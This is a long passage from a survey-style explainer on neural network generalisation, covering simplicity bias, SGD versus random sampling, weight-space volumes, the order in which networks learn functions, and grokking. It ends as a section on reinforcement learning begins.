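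Some functions appeared many times, although a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function were equally likely. The functions' probabilities followed Zipf's law, in which the function with rank r has a probability of 1/(r ln N), where N is the number of possible functions. This gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

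The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list of 128 digits, and they got similar results with other measures. Louis's group had already derived a limit of this kind for input-output maps in general, and had checked it on RNA folding:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The reasoning is similar to the earlier example of the monkey typing programs, where outputs with short descriptions are much more likely than others. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and a map with no bias would also satisfy it, so the sampling was still necessary.

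### From common functions to good predictions

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is also simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the same network on complex functions, it generalised badly. They argued that most real tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, are simple in this sense.

They also used the bias to calculate a limit on the error. Let P(S) be the chance that random weights give the right label for all m examples in a training set S. If one picks weights at random from those that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

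−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

The limit on error is low when random weights have a relatively good chance of fitting the data. For one network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the limit was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. That limit implies that P(S), the probability that random weights fit the data, was roughly 10^−620. This is far higher than the probability that coin flips would give all the right labels, which is about 10^−3010.

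If the bias explains generalisation, weakening it should make networks generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues examined this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which *Nature Communications* published in 2025. In some kinds of network, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution produces a "chaotic" regime in which complex functions are much more common. Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports that networks in this regime generalise poorly because the bias can no longer offset the large number of complex functions.

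There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a prior probability of about 2^(−aK), their total probability is about 2^((1−a)K). This total is the same at every complexity when a is 1, but when a is 0.9, it is about a thousand times larger at complexity 120 than at complexity 20.

### SGD compared with random sampling

The limit on the error assumes that training picks at random from the weights that fit the data. SGD follows a gradient, so there is no obvious reason it should do this. Valle Pérez and colleagues first checked this assumption on their seven-input network and found close agreement, with some scatter, but they had to use variants of SGD because plain SGD often failed to fit the training data.

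Testing the assumption means comparing two probabilities. One is the chance that SGD, started from random weights, ends at function f. The other is the chance that random weights compute f, given that they fit the training set:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

This holds for functions that fit S, and the probability is zero for all others. Suppose the toy neuron has one training example, which requires an output of 0 when both inputs are 1. Four of the eight weight settings fit it. Three of these always output 0, and the fourth outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Sampling at random from these four settings therefore gives the constant function three times in four.

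Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for image recognition. Their main task was to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 images and stopped as soon as it classified all of them correctly. They recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated that list as the function. They did this a million times, each from new random weights.

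Drawing random weights until some happened to fit 10,000 images was infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a mathematical shortcut. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a known multivariate normal distribution, called a Gaussian process. They used a formula to adjust this distribution to fit the training labels, then drew a million samples from the result.

There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as even or odd, but the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both random sampling and SGD. The two methods usually gave each of these functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average error was 1.61% for random sampling and 1.88% for SGD.

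Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, with several types of network and several variants of SGD. The agreement was weaker where they had to use a cruder approximation of the sampling probabilities. It improved as they increased the number of training images from 1,000 to 20,000.

### Where the two methods differ

The choice of training method still had some effect. With the Adam optimiser, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate (the size of each step) reduced the error for the larger batches to 2.14%. With a different measure of error, larger batches improved generalisation instead. Adam reached each function about as often as Adagrad did, while RMSprop and Adadelta resembled each other more than they resembled Adam and Adagrad.

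These differences matter to an engineer, since 2.67% is more than twice 1.13%, but they are small compared with the error of a labelling chosen at random from all those that fit the training images, which would be wrong about half the time. Mingard and colleagues therefore describe the bias in the parameter-function map as the main reason networks generalise, and the choice of optimiser as a smaller influence.

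The two methods agreed much less when Mingard and colleagues assigned random labels to 20% of the training images. The average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for random sampling. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD still found nearly all the functions that were common under random sampling, but most of its runs ended at functions that random sampling hardly ever produces. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias. Fitting random labels requires a complex function, and many complex functions have similar probabilities, so smaller influences on the path of training can determine which one SGD reaches.

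Mingard and colleagues themselves drew the comparison with the arrival of the frequent. Standard theories of SGD as a random sampler assume that training runs long enough to reach equilibrium, which could take an impractically long time. Schaper and Louis's theory does not require equilibrium, and Mingard and colleagues thought it might suit their experiments better because they stopped each run as soon as it fit the training data. They presented this as an analogy that needed more work.

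The use of infinitely wide networks is a more serious limitation. In his thesis, Mingard concludes that SGD approximates random sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation fails when *feature learning* occurs, that is, when training substantially changes the network's internal representation of its inputs. The close match on MNIST may therefore not hold for networks that rely on feature learning.

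### The dispute over random guessing

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues tested ordinary finite networks by drawing random weights until some fit the training data. They reported that networks found by this "guess and check" procedure generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD. They also named the *volume hypothesis*, the claim that trained networks generalise because solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-error region of weight space.

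Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that similarity to the initial weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They trained 2,000 small image-recognition networks to tell 0 from 7 with only 16 training images. SGD scored 83.6% on the test set with Chiang's initial weights, close to the 82.8% for guess and check. SGD scored 96.3% with standard initial weights.

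Chiang and colleagues drew each weight from the range −1 to 1, which is much wider than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so the error that SGD minimises is already close to zero once every training image has the right label. SGD then almost stops changing the weights, even though the boundary between the two classes may still pass very close to some of the images. Smaller weights keep the gradient large enough for SGD to move the boundary further away. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of such a network by a positive number doesn't change its answers.

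The evidence from the chaotic regime is harder to interpret because changing the spread of the initial weights alters the prior and can also alter how SGD behaves. Worse results after training may therefore not come from the prior alone.

Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guess and check, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse under both methods. They concluded that the functions SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data, the opposite of what the volume hypothesis predicts.

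The experiments used at most 32 training images because guess and check quickly becomes impractical as images are added. Labeling by coin flip gets all 16 of 16 images right about once in 65,000 attempts, and all 32 of 32 about once in four billion. The odds are different for random networks, but the number of attempts needed still rises steeply.

### Estimating volumes without guessing

Methods from statistical physics can estimate how much of weight space has a given training error and test accuracy, even when randomly chosen weights would almost never have them. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one such method to small networks that had to separate two arms of a spiral, using 40 training points. At the same low training error, random solutions averaged 83% to 87% test accuracy, depending on the network, compared with 71% to 78%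 for networks trained by gradient descent.

Yang and colleagues extended this approach to more tasks in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues found typical low-error solutions often generalised as well as or better than those found by carefully optimised SGD. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

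Peleg and Hein had used very few training examples and Yang and colleagues many more, so Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, using the ten digits of MNIST and the ten kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST.

To make the volumes countable, they restricted every weight to −1 or 1. A network with N weights then has 2^N possible settings. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, so they estimated the counts with a random walk called the Wang–Landau algorithm. Each step proposes flipping a few weights, then computes the training accuracy A and test accuracy Q of the altered network. The algorithm keeps an estimate, g(A, Q), of how many settings have each pair of accuracies, and accepts the step with probability

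min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where A′ and Q′ are the accuracies after the flip. Each visit to a pair also raises the estimate for that pair, which makes later visits less likely. This pushes the walk away from common combinations and towards rare ones. When it visits all of them about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table shows the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image, then the average test accuracy for SGD, with the difference in brackets. Accuracies are in percent and differences are in percentage points.

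| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 55.9 (27.4) | 66.6, 78.3 (11.7) | 75.0, 81.7 (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 46.2 (16.7) | 70.5, 77.0 (6.5) | 72.9, 80.0 (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 58.0 (27.1) | 68.7, 83.6 (14.9) | 77.1, 87.3 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 56.3 (24.6) | 62.1, 69.4 (7.3) | 67.3, 75.7 (8.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 49.9 (17.5) | 61.5, 67.6 (6.1) | 65.6, 72.4 (6.8) |
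| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 59.0 (25.6) | 62.0, 76.9 (14.9) | 68.1, 79.8 (11.7) |

SGD did better in every case, but its lead was much smaller with 600 images than with 30, and most of the change came between 30 and 300. Between 300 and 600, the gap grew slightly in three of the six rows, but by at most about one point, less than the variation between SGD runs. Pakman and colleagues also trained the networks on all the images at once instead of in batches. The gap then grew in only one case, the deeper network on MNIST, from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

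They also found that the solutions became more alike as the training set grew, and their test accuracies clustered more tightly around the most common value. They concluded that SGD's own bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as the amount of data grows.

The size of the gap between random solutions and gradient training depends partly on the measure. Differences in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods improve, but the ratio of their errors can still grow. With 30 images, random solutions for the base network on MNIST made about 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training. With 600 images, they made about 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4.

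The networks were also unusual in that their weights were not continuous, and the largest had only about 152,000 of them. Nobody knows whether the gap would close completely with more data. Mingard's results suggest it might, since SGD and random sampling had nearly the same error with 10,000 images, but those results relied on the approximation for infinitely wide networks.

The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang's random solutions outperformed trained networks with only 40 training points, hardly more than Peleg and Hein used. But a point on a spiral has just two coordinates, so 40 points may restrict the possible functions much more than 40 images would. Mingard's random-label experiment suggests that the strength of the bias among the remaining functions matters as well as the amount of data.

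### What theorems say about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough for proofs. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers (a matrix) from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The matrix has low rank, which means it can be built from a few patterns of rows and columns. The network represents its answer as a product of several weight matrices.

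They proved that, for several kinds of network, including linear ones, guess and check gets worse as these weight matrices become wider. In the limit, it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the measurements. For linear networks with suitably scaled random weights, they also proved that guess and check improves with depth, until it generalises perfectly. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent generalises well on this problem, so here the volume hypothesis fails for wide networks and holds for deep ones.

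Random matrices give some intuition for both results. A product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant pattern, which gives it nearly the lowest possible rank, so depth creates a bias towards simple answers. Width removes this bias because, when the layers are very wide, each entry of the product is a sum of many small random terms, and the entries behave almost independently. Measuring some combinations of the entries then reveals almost nothing about the rest.

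Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for a common type of network with continuous weights, called a ReLU network. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can compute the correct function, and one picks weights at random from all those that make a larger network, of width W and depth D, fit n examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong answer on a new input is then at most about

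wdWD / n

A large network can compute the same function as a small one with a huge number of different weight settings, because many of its weights can vary without affecting the result. Functions that a small network can compute therefore occupy a large volume of the large network's parameter space. For a small network of width w = 10 and depth d = 3 inside a large one of width W = 1,000 and depth D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights.

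Madhow and Wang's result shows that SGD isn't always necessary for good generalisation. This is a weaker claim than the volume hypothesis makes about how trained networks come to generalise, and it doesn't imply that random solutions are as good as those SGD finds. The result is also compatible with that of Alexander and colleagues, because Madhow and Wang's limit grows in proportion to W and so, with a fixed number of examples, is uninformative about extremely wide networks.

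### The volume around one trained network

Language models are far too large for these counting methods. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead estimated a *local volume*, the probability that random initial weights fall in a region around one trained network where its behaviour barely changes. They moved from the trained weights in many random directions, measured how far they could go in each before the predictions changed by more than a set threshold, and estimated the volume from these distances.

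For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The probability is so small because so many weights must have suitable values at the same time. Even if each of 31 million weights independently had a one in ten chance of being suitable, the probability would be one in 10^31,000,000.

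Random guessing would therefore never find a language model. But the volume hypothesis depends on the ratio between volumes. If one solution has a probability of 10^−1,000,000 and another 10^−1,000,010, a search that reached solutions in proportion to their volume would end at the first ten billion times as often as the second. On this view, the gradient brings the network to the low-error region, and the volumes determine where in that region it is likely to end up.

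Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training finds solutions in such exact proportion to their volume. Within a single low-error region, SGD settles faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so its results are not distributed in proportion to volume. They find it more plausible that SGD reaches separate regions in proportion to their volumes.

One test compared two image-recognition networks with 3.4 million weights each. One network had an extra training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. It did well on its ordinary training images but generalised worse, and it ended with a smaller local volume than the other network, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, it had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

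The estimates are uncertain because a few unusually flat directions can contribute nearly all of the volume, and a random sample tends to miss them. The simplest version of the method can therefore underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flat directions more often, but they don't know how close their figures are to the true volumes. The comparison between the two networks is more informative than the figure for Pythia, provided the method underestimates both volumes by similar amounts.

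### Where training ends

Most of these studies judge a solution by its test accuracy, but solutions with the same accuracy can respond very differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Some were sampled at random from low-error solutions, and others were trained with AdamW, a variant of SGD. After both memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

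The experiments also start each run from new random weights and average over the results. This method can test whether common functions are likely outcomes, but it can't show whether the function a network already computes affects which one it reaches next. Wagner's account concerns the second question.

The sampling experiments also do not record the order in which behaviours appear. The local volume of Pythia 31M shrank during training, as it would if common functions came first, but it would probably have shrunk whatever order the functions came in, because a network that has learned more has to satisfy more constraints. Mingard and colleagues came closest to measuring arrival, because they stopped each run at the first function that fit every training image. By then, the network had passed through functions that fit only some of the images, and the experiment did not record which of those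 came first.

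## The order in which gradient training learns functions

Mutation changes a genotype without regard to whether the change will help. Selection can favour a new phenotype only after mutation has produced it, so the wait depends on how often mutations produce that phenotype. Gradient descent, by contrast, can compute which way to move every weight to reduce the error before the network has computed a better function.

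Suppose a network computes a function only when each of 1,000 weights lies in a range covering a tenth of its possible values. Drawing the weights at random would produce this function once in 10^1000 attempts on average. But if the error falls whenever any one weight moves closer to its range, the gradient gives the right direction for all of them at once, and training takes about as long as it would with ten such weights. Selection can also accumulate small improvements like these, as it does in producing the beetle-shaped biomorph, but a population has to wait for mutation to supply each one.

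Gradient training has this advantage only when the error changes as the weights change. If the error stayed the same until all 1,000 weights were right, the gradient would be zero and training would have to search as blindly as an evolving population does.

The frequency account therefore needs a different mechanism for gradient training. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, a study from Louis's group. Each function has a basin of attraction, the set of initial weights from which training ends at that function. They expect a basin's size to be roughly proportional to P(f), because P(f) varies over so many orders of magnitude that other influences should matter less. They compare this to the arrival of the frequent. But the basins only determine which function training ends at, and the network may compute many others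 before then.

### Fast and slow components

The order is easiest to work out for a model that is linear in its weights, such as f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Let the two inputs be uncorrelated, with x₁ typically about 1 in size and x₂ about 0.1. Gradient flow is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move continuously. If it minimises half the average squared error, the error in each component shrinks at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

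error at time t = (error at the start) × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the average square of the input, which is 1 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂. Removing 90% of the error takes time ln 10 / λ, or about 2.3 for the first component and 230 for the second. By the time the first has lost 90% of its error, the second has lost only 2.3%.

In the same model, learning time varies far less than prior probability. To give outputs with a typical size of 1, the model can use w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, or w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10. If one draws both weights from a standard normal distribution, landing near the first setting is e^49.5, or about 3 × 10^21, times as likely as landing near the second. Gradient flow takes only 100 times as long to learn the second function as the first. It would take 3 × 10^21 times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, as discovery time is.

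In this example, the more common function still comes first. But a very large difference in frequency produces only a modest difference in time, so other influences can more easily change the order.

### Two kernels

A very wide network with suitably scaled weights trains almost like a linear model, because each weight needs to move only slightly. The *neural tangent kernel* determines which components of the function the network learns quickly and which it learns slowly. This kernel measures how much a training step that changes the output for one input also changes the output for another. P(f) depends on a different kernel, the conjugate kernel, which measures how strongly a random network's outputs for two inputs are correlated.

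Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, compared the two kernels for inputs made of −1s and 1s. They proved that both kernels split every function into the same components. Each component is the product of some set of inputs, and its λ depends only on the size of the set. In the ReLU networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, products of few inputs have the largest λ in the conjugate kernel, so random networks tend to compute simple functions. If the tangent kernel ranks the components in the same order, training also learns the simple ones first, so P(f) can predict the order of learning without causing it.

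However, λ differs between the two kernels, with complex components having a larger share of the total in the tangent kernel. Training only the last layer of a wide network follows the conjugate kernel, while training every layer follows the tangent kernel. P(f) is the same in both cases because the random starting weights are the same. From the difference in λ, Yang and Salman predicted that training every layer would work better for complex functions and training only the last layer would work better for simple ones, and they found this when they tested it.

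The ranking can also almost vanish. Yang and Salman found that random functions can resemble white noise in deep networks with large weights and S-shaped response curves, in which case P(f) gives little reason to expect training to learn one function before another.

### What networks learn first

Most early experiments on learning order used waves. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. This tendency is called spectral bias.

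Rahaman and colleagues then randomly changed the weights of a trained network. The fast waves in its output were much less robust than the slow ones, and the researchers inferred that the weight settings that express fast waves fill only a small volume. The waves learned first are therefore also more robust and, by this inference, expressed by a larger volume of weight settings. This fits the frequency account, but as in RNA, where common phenotypes are usually robust as well, the evidence doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of robustness. Rahaman and colleagues themselves explained the order by the gradients, which change the fast waves more slowly.

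In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), Basri, Jacobs and colleagues used the tangent kernel to predict that the time to learn a wave grows as the square of its number of cycles, k. In four kinds of network, including one with ten hidden layers, they measured learning times that grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15. In another example, a network learned a wave with 4 cycles after 50 passes through the data, but needed about 22,000 passes to fit a sum of that wave and one with 14 cycles. That is a ratio of about 440, whereas the square law predicts about 12, so this example is better evidence that waves with fewer cycles are learned first than that learning time follows the square law.

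Basri and colleagues proved that a two-layer network without bias terms (constants added to the input of each unit) can learn a wave with four cycles around a circle but cannot represent a slower one with three. The three-cycle wave has a λ of zero, and random weights can't produce it, so both accounts correctly predict that it will never appear.

Later work found similar patterns in ordinary image classifiers. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) discusses why different networks learn in a similar order. Chance drift from different starting points does not easily explain a shared order, but P(f), the tangent kernel and the data could each produce it.

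Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied which statistics of the data a network uses. They edited images of one class so that the values of each pixel had the same distribution as in another class. A dog edited to match goldfish still looks like a dog to a person. Between roughly step 16 and step 4,096 of training, networks tended to assign edited images to the class they had been edited to match, most often at around step 512. Later the networks stopped doing this because they had come to rely on more complex statistics. Language models similarly got better at predicting artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single words or word pairs, then got worse, and later improved again by learning from the context.

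These experiments rank functions by how fast they vary or by the statistics they depend on. Neither ranking is the same as a ranking by P(f), although simple functions probably come first in all three.

### Learning in stages

Training often alternates between long plateaus, where the error hardly changes, and sudden drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain this pattern by saddle points, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would still reduce the error. They proved that when a wider network imitates the best solution of a network with one hidden unit, for example by leaving its other units at zero, the wider network's gradient is also zero. Training from small weights can pass close to a one-unit solution, then a two-unit solution, and so on, slowing down near each.

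In linear networks, the training data determine which patterns are learned first. Near the start of training, a pattern that links inputs to outputs grows as e^(st), where s is its strength in the data and t is time. If two patterns start at a size of 0.001 and have strengths of 2 and 1, the stronger reaches a size of about 1 by time 3.5, while the weaker reaches only 0.03.

A unit's head start matters more in simplified attention networks. In the simplest version, a unit of size v grows at a rate of v². Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, so the first is 25% larger. At time 99 the first reaches 1 while the second is still at 0.038, which makes the first about 26 times as large.

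Zhang, Saxe and Latham varied network width, pattern strength, and the size and structure of the initial weights. Extra width hardly affected linear networks but shortened the plateaus in attention networks, where it makes the largest starting values more alike. When all the patterns were equally strong, linear networks kept only the first plateau, while attention networks still had later ones. Larger random initial weights also shortened the plateaus.

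Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, found a related bias in deep networks that start from small weights. Along the best route away from the first saddle, one pattern dominates each of the deeper layers by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4) in layer ℓ. This lower bound is only 2 in the sixteenth layer, so the guaranteed bias is fairly weak.

None of this work ranks the stages by P(f), and the mechanism doesn't depend on volume. For example, two patterns in a linear network can be equally simple and differ only in strength. The network learns the stronger one first, even though it needs larger weights, which if anything makes it rarer among random networks. The order of learning may still often match the order by P(f), since Madhow and Wang's result suggests that functions a small network can compute fill a large volume of a bigger network's parameter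 space.

### Drift among equally good solutions

Wagner's account depends on neutral networks, and weight space has a close counterpart. If a model f = abx has two weights, a and b, and the correct function is f = x, then any pair with ab = 1 computes it. Two such settings are a = b = 1 and a = 4, b = 1/4, and a continuous curve of correct settings joins them. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that the low-error solutions of large networks also form one connected region, even though some generalise better than others.

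Robustness varies along such a region. Changing b by 0.01 changes the product ab by 0.04 when a is 4, but by only 0.01 when a is 1. In machine learning, this kind of robustness is usually called flatness. Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that in the seven-input network, functions with a higher P(f) tended to have flatter surroundings. But flatness depends on how the weights are scaled, which can change without changing the function.

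Gradient flow cannot move along the curve because the gradient there is zero. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient flow also keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting weights determine where on the curve it stops. Real training uses finite steps and random batches, which slowly change a² − b². Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, can change it much faster.

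This movement is less random than neutral drift. Weight decay pulls the two weights towards a = b, where they are smallest. Beneventano and Pinto (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, found that training with small batches shrinks the weights on irrelevant inputs to zero. The effect is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Training on all the data at once reached a similar error but left those weights in place.

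Wagner's account also requires different new functions to lie next to different parts of a connected region. Moving along the curve ab = 1 brings no new kind of function within reach, just as rewiring idle logic gates did not. *The Grokked Illusion* provides some evidence that position matters in larger networks, since networks with the same accuracy kept different amounts of what they had learned after further training. But that experiment measured what the networks forgot, not how many new functions they could reach.

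### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data quickly but generalises only much later. Researchers first reported this in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic. At first sight, it looks like a population drifting along a neutral network until it finds a fitter phenotype.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67. They used half of all possible problems as training data. They then used an algorithm related to Wang–Landau to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training error and test accuracy.

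Two of the tasks produced grokking. In both, typical solutions with low training error generalised much better than the memorising solutions that training reached first. This counts against a simple version of the frequency account, because the memorising solutions came first even though they filled less of weight space. Volume in weight space predicted where training ended better than it predicted which solutions came first. In the third task, even typical low-error solutions failed to generalise.

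The results also count against the idea that the network drifts until it happens to find a rare exit. That should produce a bottleneck, with very few solutions of intermediate test accuracy, but Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no bottleneck. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a map of only two quantities can hide a bottleneck that would be visible in others.

They compare grokking to glass. A liquid that cools too fast solidifies before its molecules can settle into an ordered arrangement, and then rearranges very slowly. They argue that training similarly reduces the error so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorising solution, where small gradients slow further progress. When they fixed the overall size of the weights at 30, grokking mostly disappeared, and training stayed close to the typical solutions.

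An optimiser called WanD adds random motion and pushes the network away from error levels it has already visited. A network trained with WanD learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps, similar to one trained with the standard optimiser AdamW, but with almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalising. WanD has worked only on arithmetic tasks so far, and it is sensitive to its settings.

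A rival explanation gives weight decay the main role. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyses training with very weak weight decay. The network first fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay, then moves slowly towards smaller weights along a connected set of points where the gradient of the error is zero. This second phase begins after a time of order 1/λ, where λ is now the strength of the weight decay, so halving the weight decay should roughly double the delay. As in Wagner's account, the network moves through a region of equal error, but it follows a definite path instead of wandering.

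WanD's solutions had large weights, with an overall size of about 175, so a network can generalise without small weights. Weight decay could still end the delay in ordinary training, however. Other researchers attribute grokking to a change in how the network represents its inputs, to a shift from dense to sparse subnetworks, or to instabilities in optimisers such as Adam. Zhang, Shang and colleagues consider all three compatible with their own explanation.

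A plateau in the error can also hide steady progress. In a parity task, the network has to report whether an odd number of k particular inputs, out of n, are switched on. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks learned this suddenly, after roughly n^O(k) steps. A signal that distinguishes the relevant inputs had been growing throughout without affecting the error, so the networks were not drifting at random. Still, the number of possible sets of k inputs also grows roughly as n^k, so the gradient gives little advantage over trying the sets one by one.

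### When the training set-up decides

The outcome sometimes depends on factors that neither account considers, such as the scale of the initial weights. Das and colleagues varied only this scale in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training data, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this gap.

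The gap was only 4.3 points with Adam. With a standard combination of a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the gap was zero and accuracy reached 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the bias that matters in practice comes from the whole training procedure, not just the parameter-function map.

P(f) probably can't explain the gap. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer, so multiplying all the initial weights by a constant should barely change the function the network computes. But it does change how large a given training step is relative to the weights. Training reaches different functions, even though the same ones are available in each case. However, the experiment measured final accuracy and did not record the order in which the networks learned anything.

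How long the effect lasts depends on the total weight decay, which is its strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If weight decay acted alone, a total of T would shrink the initial weights to a fraction e^(−T) of their original size. In one comparison, the gap was still 17.4 points at a total of 0.94, which would shrink the weights to 39%, but fell to less than one point at a total of 4.7, which would shrink them to about 1%.

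The amount of training data also affects which function a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compressing the training labels. The compressed length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a simple shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of corrections per example, while a more complex rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The shortcut takes fewer bits in total below 2,250 examples, and the complex rule takes fewer above that. In their experiments, networks switched between features in the order this theory predicts as the training set grew.

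If a rule's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its description, the frequency account gives the same switching point when the prior is weighed against the data. The prior P(f) alone would always favour the shortcut.

The arrangement of the inputs can also change which functions are easy to learn. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learned high-frequency waves more easily when the data lay along a more intricate curve.

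### How to tell the accounts apart

The seven-input network would be good for testing the order directly, because each of its functions can be written in full as a list of 128 outputs. One could train the network on a chosen function and record all 128 outputs after every step.

If the frequency account is right, among the functions that get, say, 100 outputs right, the network should usually pass through those with the highest P(f), whatever function it computed at the start. Wagner's account predicts that the starting function matters, and that networks that have spread over a large region of equal error will reach a greater variety of new functions. If the slope of the error determines the order in which functions are learned, that order should follow the tangent kernel in very wide networks, and the strength of the patterns in the data in linear networks that start from small weights.

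One could separate the effect of P(f) from that of the slope by training only the last layer in some runs and every layer in others, starting from the same random weights. P(f) would be identical in both, so any consistent difference in the order in which the functions are learned would have to come from training.

Testing Wagner's prediction requires networks that all compute the same function. Some would continue training with noisy gradients until their weights had spread out, and the rest would not be trained further. All would then be trained on the same new task. If the first group passed through more kinds of function, drift would have widened the range of functions that training could reach. The two groups would need weights of similar size, since Das and colleagues' results show that the scale of the weights alone can change the outcome.

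The length of a plateau could also help distinguish random search from directed movement. If a search has the same small chance of success at every step, the waiting times across runs have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. A delay that is nearly the same in every run, and doubles when weight decay halves, would suggest directed movement.

The test of P(f) would work best for functions common enough to appear repeatedly in a random sample. Rarer functions would require approximations, such as the one for infinitely wide networks.

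## Which behaviours reinforcement learning finds, and arguments about learned goals

In supervised training, every example comes with the right answer, so the gradient can raise the probability of an answer the network has never given. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a grader gives it only a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method after pretraining to make language models better at mathematics, programming and conversation.

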